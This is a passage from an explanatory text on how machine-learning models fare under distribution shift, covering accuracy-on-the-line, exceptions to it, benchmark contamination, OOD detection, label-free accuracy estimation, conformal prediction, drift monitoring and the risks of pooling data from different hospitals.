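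On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in 1,060 models' scores on CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built to imitate the original. For satellite images from later years, with each model scored on the region of the world where it did worst, the figure was 98.4% across 162 models. The fit was weaker for photographs from new wildlife cameras, at 88% for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for models trained from scratch.

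The line is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled. Miller and colleagues plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable falls below z. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% covers more distance on the plot than a rise from 50% to 51%.

A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose each image is a list of d numbers, x, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The images of each class scatter around a centre, yμ, with noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier answers with the sign of θ·x, where θ is a list of weights scaled to length 1. Its accuracy on familiar data is

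acc_P = Φ( θ·μ / σ )

A new source then weakens the signal by a factor α, multiplies the noise by γ, and moves the class centres a distance β in some direction Δ. Substituting these changes gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + β θ·Δ / (γσ)

If Δ is a random direction and d is large, Δ is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term nearly vanishes. Every classifier then lies close to the same line, with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that scores 90% on familiar data will score about 81.5% on the new source, and one that scores 95% will score about 87.5%.

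This derivation requires the shift to be unrelated to the features that the classifiers use, so the pattern should fail when the two are related. Suppose the shift reverses a shortcut, such as a corner token that marks the hospital with sicker patients in training but the one with healthier patients afterwards. The last term will be large and negative for classifiers that rely heavily on the token, while those that ignore it will be unaffected, so the classifiers will no longer fall on the same line.

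The line provides a baseline for judging whether a training method makes models more robust. *Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its familiar score:

effective robustness = acc_Q(f) − line(acc_P(f))

On the line with slope 0.7, a model that scores 90% on familiar data and 86% on the new source has an effective robustness of 4.5 points. A model that scores 95% and 87.5% has no effective robustness but is more accurate on both. A hospital choosing between them would want the second model, though a researcher looking for better training methods might learn more from the first.

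*Accuracy on the line* gives developers a reason to expect that improving a model's accuracy on same-source data will also improve it on data from other sources. But to fit the line for phone photographs, they need labelled phone photographs and several models to test on them. Methods that don't use labels need further assumptions. A line fitted for one shift may not apply to another.

### Exceptions to the line

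Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, in which models look for tumours in microscope images of tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital that used different staining and imaging. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals did not show which models would fail at the new one, as one would expect of an underspecified problem. Training first on ImageNet did not tighten the relationship between the two accuracies, though heavily varying the training images reduced the spread.

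In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same collection using ten networks that differed only in their random start. They repeatedly retrained the final layer of each network, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The differences on familiar data were small, but the pattern became obvious when they also trained final layers designed to rely on different features.

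They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of how they sampled models. When the researchers kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trade-off was no longer visible. They found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, including the waterbird photographs, where the background serves as a shortcut. Developers who stop training when the same-source score peaks may therefore discard a version that would work better on new data, although these results don't show that the inverse pattern is the norm.

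Mislabelled training data can also reverse the relationship. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world served as a shortcut. When they corrupted each label with a probability of 50% and trained the networks until they fitted every example, the networks that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on shifted data. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean and, less closely, when the labels were noisy but the networks did not fit them all, for example because training stopped early.

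If somebody mislabels an image of a healthy chest "pneumonia", nothing in the lungs justifies the label, so a network that fits it has to use some irrelevant detail of that image. Relying on one such detail hardly affects its predictions on other images. But a network that memorises thousands of mistakes becomes slightly sensitive to thousands of irrelevant details, and a new scanner may change many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. In their simulations, more training data with the same share of wrong labels raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, because there were more mistakes to memorise. A 50% rate of wrong labels is extreme, though, and most real datasets should have far fewer.

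Even when classifiers that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on a new test set as a whole, the reverse may be true for a large part of that set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 classifiers on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across the classifiers, accuracy on the first four collections and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a method called OODSelect to search for images on which the relationship was reversed. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to make the correlation as low as possible while keeping a chosen number of images. The correlation was −0.60 on a selection of 55,000 of the 71,433 images, or 77%.

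The trend in 77% of the images can be the opposite of the overall trend. Suppose model A scores 76% on that large group and 60% on the rest, while model B scores 74% and 90%. A's overall accuracy is 72.3% and B's is 77.7%. B is more accurate overall because it is so much better on the smaller group, even though it is slightly worse for most patients.

This example also shows why the size of the group can mislead. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.60 shows only that classifiers with better scores on familiar data tended to do worse on the group. It does not show that the best classifier became the worst, or how many percentage points separated the classifiers.

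There are good reasons to believe the groups are more than a product of the search. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the final correlation on classifiers they had not used to choose the images. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was weak in the most frequently misclassified images, so the chosen images were not merely the difficult ones. The effect varied between datasets. In a test on sketches of everyday objects, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

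The X-ray group is hard to describe in medical terms. A label for less common conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68% of the chosen images and 61% of the full set, a fairly small difference. The search also needs labelled images from the new source and hundreds of trained models. A hospital is unlikely to have these, but it can compare candidate models on each finding that matters to it instead of choosing by the overall score.

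### Is the test new to the model?

A shifted test depends on the model not having been trained on similar data, which is hard to check when developers start from a network that others trained on web data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalisation requires an unseen test source but does not address what data such a network may already have been trained on.

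Researchers disagreed about this in the case of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web and did unusually well on sketches, paintings and other images that classifiers trained on ImageNet handle poorly. But on CIFAR-10 and the test set made to imitate it, Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models only slightly above the line.

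In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for the high effective robustness of CLIP and similar models. They concluded that the diversity of the training images was the main cause, and that the captions, the loss function and the number of images contributed little.

But a diverse web collection probably includes many sketches and paintings, so the tests may not have been out-of-distribution for CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed training images that closely resembled the test images, until the remaining images were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but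 still did well overall.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed whole styles from the training data instead and found that a large part of CLIP's performance on drawings and similar images depended on having trained on such images. The two results are compatible because removing close matches for a test sketch of a dog still leaves thousands of other sketches from which a model can learn how sketches represent things.

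Whether CLIP generalised to sketches or trained on them makes no difference to someone who only wants to classify sketches, but it matters when that success is used to predict how well the model will handle another format. If a general-purpose model reads phone photographs of X-rays well because its training data contained many such photographs, there is little reason to expect it to read images from a new kind of scanner as well.

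*Contamination* occurs when test questions or their answers appear in the training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for which a model must write working fixes, was for some time a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark had lost its value for that purpose, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

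OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% had faulty test programs that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI chose these problems because models failed them, so they do not represent the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems had no such faults, the overall share would be about 16%.

Contamination raises a model's score, while faulty test programs lower it. The two flaws may also interact, because a model that has memorised the original fix could pass a test program that rejects other correct solutions. Among high-scoring models, a higher score could then reflect more memorisation rather than better programming.

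### How tuning wears out a test

A shifted test can lose its value even if none of its cases enter the training data, because developers may use it to choose between models. Suppose they compare 100 versions of the X-ray classifier on 400 labelled phone photographs, and every version has a true accuracy of 80% on such photographs. Each measured score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the scores will vary by chance. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy on average, or 85%. The developers would then report a five-point improvement when there was none. In practice, the versions will share many of their errors, so the apparent improvement will usually be smaller.

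Collecting more photographs reduces this kind of luck, but developers may still choose a version because it suits the source of the photographs. Suppose all the photographs come from one phone at one desk, and one version happens to cope well with the glare from that desk's lamp. That version is better on those photographs, and more photographs from the same desk would only confirm it. Once the developers choose it for that reason, the desk has become one of the sources that shaped the model, so the model's score there is no longer evidence of how it will perform on an unseen source.

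Reusing a test set does not always do much damage. Researchers had tuned models on the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests for years before others built imitations of them. If much of the apparent progress had come from exploiting quirks of the original images, the more heavily tuned models should have fallen below the line relating accuracy on the original tests to accuracy on the new ones. Miller and colleagues found that the models stayed very close to it. However, those tests contained many thousands of images, and the imitations followed the original collection process. A few hundred phone photographs from a single desk offer much less protection against the effects of reuse.

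Developers have to choose between versions of a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for handling new sources is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. If developers choose by the same-source score, they keep the shifted test unused, but Teney and colleagues show that this can lead them to pick the wrong version. Choosing by the shifted test avoids that problem, but repeated use makes its score a less reliable measure of performance on unfamiliar data.

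One solution is to collect two sets of shifted data, preferably from different places. The developers use the first as often as they like to compare versions, and score only the final choice on the second. If they change the model because of that score, or repeat the test after each update, the second set has also become development data, and they need a new one for the final test.

### What each test supports

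| Test | What a good result supports | What must be true for it to carry over to a new format |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source test | Average accuracy on new cases from the training sources | The change of format makes no difference to the model's accuracy |
| Same-source test sorted by format | Accuracy on each recorded format, with a wide margin for rare ones | The model handles the new format as well as one of the recorded ones |
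| Same content in a changed format | Accuracy after that particular change | The real change matches the tested one, and no other change interacts with it |
| Leaving one source out | How well the training procedure copes with a new source similar to the existing ones | The new format differs from the training sources no more than they differ from each other |
| External validation | Accuracy at that institution, with its patients, labels and equipment | The institution already uses the new format, or the format has no effect |
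| Accuracy on the line | Which models are likely to do better under a shift that developers have already measured | The new format preserves the trend, and the chosen model is not an exception |
| Public benchmark | Accuracy on the benchmark's questions, if the scoring is sound | The questions were new to the model, and the new format is no harder for it |
| Fresh labelled cases in the new format | Accuracy on that format at that site, within sampling error | Future cases resemble the tested ones, and nobody used those cases to choose the model |

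## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating accuracy without labels

Labelled cases in a new format give the best evidence of how a model handles it, but a hospital that starts receiving phone photographs of X-rays may wait weeks for confirmed diagnoses. Until then, it has only the images and the classifier's outputs. It can try to recognise unfamiliar images, estimate the classifier's accuracy on them, or have the classifier list several possible diagnoses instead of giving one.

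### A score and a threshold

An *OOD detector* scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is based on the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its top answer. Lower confidence counts as more unfamiliar.

Other detectors measure distance in the model's feature space. In the deep nearest-neighbour method, developers run a reference set of familiar images through the network, take each image's features from the last hidden layer and scale them to length 1. They measure the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the set. If they are willing to flag 1% of familiar images, they set the threshold so that 99% of these distances fall within it. The detector flags any new image whose distance to its nearest neighbour in the reference set exceeds the threshold.

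Suppose 10,000 images arrive in a month, including 200 phone photographs. At the 1% threshold, the detector wrongly flags 98 of the 9,800 ordinary X-rays. If it catches 60% of the photographs, it misses 80. A looser threshold that flags 5% of ordinary X-rays might catch 90% of the photographs and miss only 20, but it would wrongly flag 490 ordinary X-rays. These would make up about 73% of all flagged images.

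The hospital can set the false-alarm rate using familiar images alone. The miss rate depends on the new format, so the hospital cannot measure it without examples of that format.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A flag would be most useful if it meant the model was likely to be wrong. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, using radar images of ten kinds of target. They trained 50 copies of a network on simulated images with heavy random noise added, and set a nearest-neighbour threshold meant to flag 1% of such images. The table gives the range across the four copies they studied in detail.

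| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones from similar angles, yet all four networks were more accurate on the clean images. The networks did better on these partly because 806 of the 1,345 clean images were the originals from which the researchers had made the noisy training images. This overlap makes the flags look even less useful, because for one network the detector flagged 1,238 clean images, at least 699 of which must have been originals.

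On the steep-angle images, the network with the most inputs flagged as unfamiliar was also the most accurate, although that set had only 114 images. Across all 50 networks, the share of images that passed as familiar had a correlation of 0.36 with accuracy on the real images from similar angles, and no significant correlation with accuracy on the other three sets.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good proxy for the model's performance. Its flags were somewhat informative, since accuracy on the real images from similar angles was 10 to 24 points lower for flagged images than for the rest. But they would have made a poor filter, because about 223 of the weakest network's 417 errors on these images were on ones the detector had passed.

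A distance score measures how far an image's features have moved from the training examples, but the model makes an error only if they cross the boundary between two answers. Removing the noise presumably moved the features a long way without making one target look like another. Most tests of OOD detectors use new classes, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, where every answer the model can give is wrong. When only the format is new, the model can still give the right answer, so a detector's flag is weaker evidence of an error.

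Feature distances can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distances to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network could classify its training images without learning features that separate dogs from cats. Low confidence does not always indicate an unfamiliar input either. A classifier may be only 50% confident about an ordinary X-ray because of a faint shadow.

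The hospital therefore has to decide whether to catch errors or new kinds of input. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple confidence scores were best at catching misclassified images, but the best score for detecting unfamiliar images depended on the type of network and the size of the shift.

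### What familiar examples cannot teach a detector

The choice of features is one obstacle to building a better detector. When Li and colleagues kept only the features most useful for detecting a particular unfamiliar dataset, the AUC of a standard distance score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the features chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others, so developers would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar data the model would receive.

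Detection also has mathematical limits. If the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, some inputs could have come from either, and no rule can sort them without error. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that learning can fail even when the distributions do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that this is true even if the detector can collect as many familiar examples as it needs. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many distributions, which differ in whether they treat the gaps between the examples as familiar.

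Detection becomes possible under further assumptions, such as that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. However, the assumption is about data that nobody has seen yet. It may hold for phone photographs with strong moiré, which may lie far from every digital original, but fail for files from a slightly different scanner. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

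### Estimating accuracy from confidence and agreement

The hospital might be able to estimate how many photographs the classifier gets wrong, even if it cannot tell which ones. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose one method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose the classifier gets 942 of 1,000 held-out X-rays right. The developers find the confidence level that exactly 942 of the 1,000 X-rays exceed, though these need not be the 942 the classifier got right. If 810 of 1,000 unlabelled phone photographs exceed that level, the developers estimate that the classifier is 81% accurate on photographs.

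Another approach compares the answers of several models. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so more disagreement suggests more errors. As described earlier, plotting models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data often gives points close to a line. This approach assumes that the rates at which pairs of models agree on the two kinds of data follow the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so developers can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data.

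In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation exceeded 0.7.

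| Dataset | What changed | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to small photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| FMoW | Year and region of satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital supplying tissue images | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
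| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CheXpert | Only one group of ill patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods for estimating accuracy without labels worked on artificially corrupted data, the most common test in earlier papers, but many failed on real shifts. A high correlation between estimated and true accuracy also shows only that a method can rank models, not that an estimate of 81% is close to the true accuracy.

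The agreement method's failure on tissue images is unsurprising, because in that collection accuracy at familiar hospitals did not predict accuracy at the new one. Yu and colleagues suggest that models may be overconfident on data where a shortcut fails. In the chest X-ray test, an extreme case, every patient was ill, so a classifier's accuracy was the share of patients it called ill. A classifier that confidently called most of them healthy would have received a high accuracy estimate even though most of its answers were wrong.

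### Why the estimates need assumptions

Better methods for estimating accuracy without labels may fail less often, but Garg and colleagues proved that none can work for every shift. Even if we knew the training distribution and the distribution of new inputs perfectly, we could determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if that knowledge also determined P(Y|X) there, the probability of each label given the input. This requires an assumption about the kind of shift.

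Suppose half of a hospital's patients have pneumonia. A certain shadow appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 30% of those without it, and the classifier reports pneumonia whenever the shadow is present. It is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, the shadow appears on 84% of X-rays instead of 60%. There are at least two possible explanations:

- Under label shift, the shadow is more common because 90% of the patients have pneumonia. The accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%.
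- Under covariate shift, a patient with the shadow still has pneumonia 75% of the time, and a patient without it is still healthy 87.5% of the time. The accuracy is 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so no method can estimate the accuracy correctly in both. If the second hospital also defines pneumonia differently, the accuracy could be almost anything.

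Labelling a random sample of 100 photographs avoids this problem. If the true accuracy is about 80%, the estimate will usually be within 8 percentage points of it, whatever the kind of shift.

### Sets of answers with a promised coverage

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers designed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*. Suppose the hospital wants 90% coverage. The developers take 99 labelled cases, called calibration cases, that they kept out of training. They score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.85. For a new patient, the program then lists every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%.

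The guarantee holds if the new case is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the correct diagnosis. The model doesn't need to be accurate, because a poor model produces longer lists. But the 90% is an average over all patients, and coverage may be much lower for a rare format.

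Phone photographs are not exchangeable with digital originals. If the classifier tends to give the correct diagnosis a lower probability on photographs, more than 10% of the new scores will exceed 0.85, and coverage will fall by an unknown amount.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for some shifts by giving each calibration case a weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where q and p are the probabilities of input x at the new and old sources. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this requires that the ratio is known and that P(Y|X) has not changed. The new case has a weight too, but its score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The new case's share of the total weight is

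w(x_new) / ( Σ w(x_i) + w(x_new) )

If this share exceeds 10%, the cut-off becomes infinite and the program lists every diagnosis.

In the hospital where portable X-rays make up 80% of cases instead of 5%, each portable X-ray has a weight of 16 and each fixed-machine X-ray has a weight of about 0.21. With 100 calibration cases, five of them portable, the weights add up to 100. A new portable X-ray's share is then 16/116, or 14%, so the program lists everything. With 1,000 calibration cases, the share is only 1.6%, and the lists become useful again. Those 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to only about 78 unweighted ones by a common rule of thumb, (Σw)² / Σw². *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this reduction in effective sample size makes coverage more variable.

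Weighting calibration cases, like weighting training examples, cannot help with inputs outside the support of the data. If the new source supplies only phone photographs and the calibration set has none, every calibration case has a weight of zero, and the only safe list contains every diagnosis.

With language models, there are too many possible prompts to estimate how probable each one is. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt into 384 numbers that reflect its meaning. They then train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, and use its outputs to calculate approximate weights. They also replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the calibration cases, so that the program is less likely to list every answer.

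The experiments used 16 open models and multiple-choice questions with six options. The methods were calibrated on one subject and tested on another, across all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For every model, the standard method fell well short of the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and for several models it missed the target on more than half. The new method raised every model's median coverage but produced modestly larger sets of answers.

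This method loses the exact 90% guarantee. Its own guarantee includes an error term that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects, and nobody can measure that difference without labels from the new subject. Limiting the new prompt's weight also has a drawback. Without the limit, the method can list every answer, which at least lets users see that the calibration cases are irrelevant. The questions all had the same layout, so the experiment tested new subjects, not new formats.

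### Monitoring a model in use

*Drift monitoring* repeats such checks as data arrive, which makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run independently every week for a year, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses a sequential test, which limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole period. The test raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on its original error by more than a chosen tolerance.

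With labels, the test needs few assumptions. Without them, the researchers use low confidence as a stand-in for errors. Call a case uncertain if the model's confidence falls below a threshold. They assume that, on average over the new data,

uncertain and right (new) ≤ uncertain and right (old) + confident and wrong (new)

Adding the new cases that are uncertain and wrong to both sides gives

error rate (new) ≥ share uncertain (new) − share uncertain and right (old)

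If the model was uncertain but right on 8% of the old cases, and is uncertain on 30% of the new ones, it must be wrong on at least 22% of them. Schirmer and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the monitor reliably detected excessive error without raising false alarms.

The assumption can fail if a new format makes the classifier less confident but no less accurate, which may cause a false alarm. If the classifier is confident and wrong, the assumption holds but the lower bound stays low, so there may be no alarm. This could happen when the software reads a 12-bit scan as an 8-bit file. A simple log of each file's type and bit depth would reveal the change on the first day.

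After an alarm, the hospital can ask for the original files, send images to a radiologist or stop using the classifier for that source. None of these steps makes the classifier more accurate. In the earlier example, the 1% threshold sends 120 of the 200 phone photographs to a radiologist and leaves 80 to the classifier. If the classifier gets 60% of photographs right, about 32 of those 80 patients will receive a wrong result. If a clinic switches entirely to phone photographs, a perfect detector would send all of the clinic's images to radiologists, leaving none for the classifier.

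The radiologists' diagnoses give the hospital labelled photographs that it can use for testing or retraining. To estimate accuracy, the radiologists should also check a random sample of the photographs that the detector passed, because the flagged ones may be unusually difficult.

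## When adding a data source to the training set lowers accuracy

Once radiologists have labelled a few thousand phone photographs of X-rays, the hospital can add them to its training set and train a new classifier from scratch on all the data. The new classifier then has no earlier abilities to lose. However, more examples reliably help only if they come from the distribution on which people will use the model. If they come from another source, the new classifier can be worse than one trained on the old data alone.

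### More data, but from elsewhere

Let a be the share of training examples that come from a new source Q, with the rest from the original source P. Training then minimises an estimate of

(1 − a) R_P(f) + a R_Q(f)

The total variation distance between this mixture and P is a · TV(P, Q), so if Q supplies three quarters of the examples, the mixture is three quarters of the way from P to Q. That suits a hospital that will soon receive mostly photographs. But if the hospital will still receive mostly digital originals, and no single model does well on both formats, accuracy on the originals may fall.

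The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a plain average. Suppose a hospital estimates its patients' average blood pressure from 100 readings with a standard deviation of 20. The expected squared error is 20²/100, or 4. It then adds 300 readings from a second hospital where the true average is b points higher. The pooled average is 0.75b too high but varies less by chance, so its expected squared error is

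(0.75b)² + 20²/400 = 0.5625b² + 1

Pooling helps if b is below about 2.3 points. If both hospitals had 100 times as many readings, b would have to be below 0.23. The more data a hospital already has, the more similar a new source must be to be worth adding. This fits the finding in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) that training across several hospitals was most clearly useful when local data were limited. According to the same paper, a common record format does not guarantee that pooling will improve every model.

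In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) measured this trade-off on real data. In one experiment, models predicted people's income from US census data. Adding 12,000 Californians to a training set of 4,000 South Dakotans lowered accuracy on South Dakotans by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of the five kinds of model. But it raised accuracy on a test set drawn from all the sources, for example from 76.8% to 78.4% for logistic regression, a simple model that gives each input a single weight.

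Their main experiment used intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals and more than 28,000 models that predicted which patients would die. Each hospital supplied records of 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. The researchers scored the models by AUC, which here measures how well a model ranks patients by risk of dying.

To decide which hospitals to add, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. Their distance score is the average probability the classifier assigns to the candidate hospital when given that hospital's records. The score is about 0.5 if the two hospitals' records look the same and close to 1 if they are easy to distinguish.

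For one hospital, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.842 when trained on that hospital's data alone. Adding data from the three nearest hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, but adding data from the three farthest lowered it to 0.826, even though the training set was larger. (Where the paper reports the 0.855, "worst" is a misprint for "best".) With a mixture drawn from all the hospitals, the AUC stayed at 0.842.

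These differences are small. Most of the hospitals had death rates of 5–10%, so a test set of 400 patients contains only about 20 to 40 deaths, although averaging over 25 models and data splits reduces the noise. The distance score is also a weak guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, it correlated at −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital moved to the other, so it explains about 9% of the variation. But it needs few records, since scores from 50 closely matched scores from 2,000, and it predicted the change in AUC better than differences in age, sex, race or death rate, none of which had a significant correlation.

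At the same hospital, adding the three nearest sources raised AUC but lowered accuracy for the worst-served racial group from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the drop.

At another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even when data from the three farthest sources was added. The researchers connect this with the common belief that deep learning benefits more from extra data. Flexibility may also matter, because a neural network can learn that the same measurement means different things in different hospitals' records.

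### When the labels disagree

Extra data can also lower accuracy by pairing the same inputs with different outputs. In a toy experiment, Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 examples of y = sin(x) and then added 90 examples of y = −sin(x). If a model minimises squared error and cannot distinguish the sources, its best prediction is the weighted average, 0.1 sin(x) − 0.9 sin(x) = −0.8 sin(x). This prediction has the wrong sign for almost every case from the original source, and the test error on that source grew as the researchers added examples.

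Hospitals rarely disagree completely about labels, but Cohen and colleagues found very low agreement between different groups' pneumonia labels for the same NIH images. If two hospitals define pneumonia differently, a model trained on their pooled data may learn a compromise that matches neither definition. If the model can recognise which hospital an image came from, it may learn both definitions, and it is then unclear which one it will apply to images from a third hospital.

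A source's labels may contain almost no usable information. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) examined G1020, a public collection of eye photographs, in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and typically enlarges the "cup", a hollow in the optic disc at the back of the eye. In G1020, the average ratio of cup to disc was 0.461 in eyes labelled normal and 0.469 in eyes labelled as having glaucoma. Networks trained and tested within G1020 had an average AUC of 0.523, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The labels may be unreliable, or the images may lack the necessary detail. Either way, there was little reason to expect G1020 to help, and the researchers kept it out of their main training sets.

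### How pooling creates a shortcut

Pooling images from two hospitals with different disease rates can create a shortcut that neither hospital's data contained, as in Zech and colleagues' study, because a model can then use an image's source to help predict the diagnosis.

Pneumonia appears on 6.82% of the X-rays in a public collection called MIMIC and on 1.31% of those from the NIH. The odds of pneumonia are therefore 0.073 (0.0682/0.9318) for a MIMIC image and 0.013 (0.0131/0.9869) for an NIH image. Based on the source alone, the odds are about 5.5 times as high for the MIMIC image.

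Suppose a certain shadow is 20 times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in X-rays without it. A model trained on MIMIC alone multiplies the odds of pneumonia in MIMIC by 20 and gives any image with the shadow a 59% chance of pneumonia, including images from the NIH. After the developers add the NIH's data, a model that recognises the source still gives MIMIC images with the shadow 59%, but gives NIH images with it only 21%. Average accuracy improves, because most NIH patients with the shadow don't have pneumonia. But with a cut-off of 50%, the new model misses NIH patients with pneumonia whom the old model would have caught, so accuracy on those with the disease falls.

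In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how often adding a hospital does this kind of damage. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both on held-out images from both collections. The test therefore included images from the added source, which should favour adding it. They measured worst-group accuracy over four groups, the patients with and without the label at each hospital.

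This gave 108 comparisons, each repeated with three random seeds. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of them (43%). When the researchers cut the pooled set to the size of the original one, adding the hospital lowered accuracy in 51% of comparisons, so part of the benefit of pooling had come from having more images.

If the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, accuracy should rise for ill patients at the hospital with the higher disease rate and for healthy patients at the other, and fall for the remaining two groups. A network that had simply become better at reading lungs should not lose accuracy on any group. Compton and colleagues found the pattern expected from the shortcut in 37 of the 47 cases.

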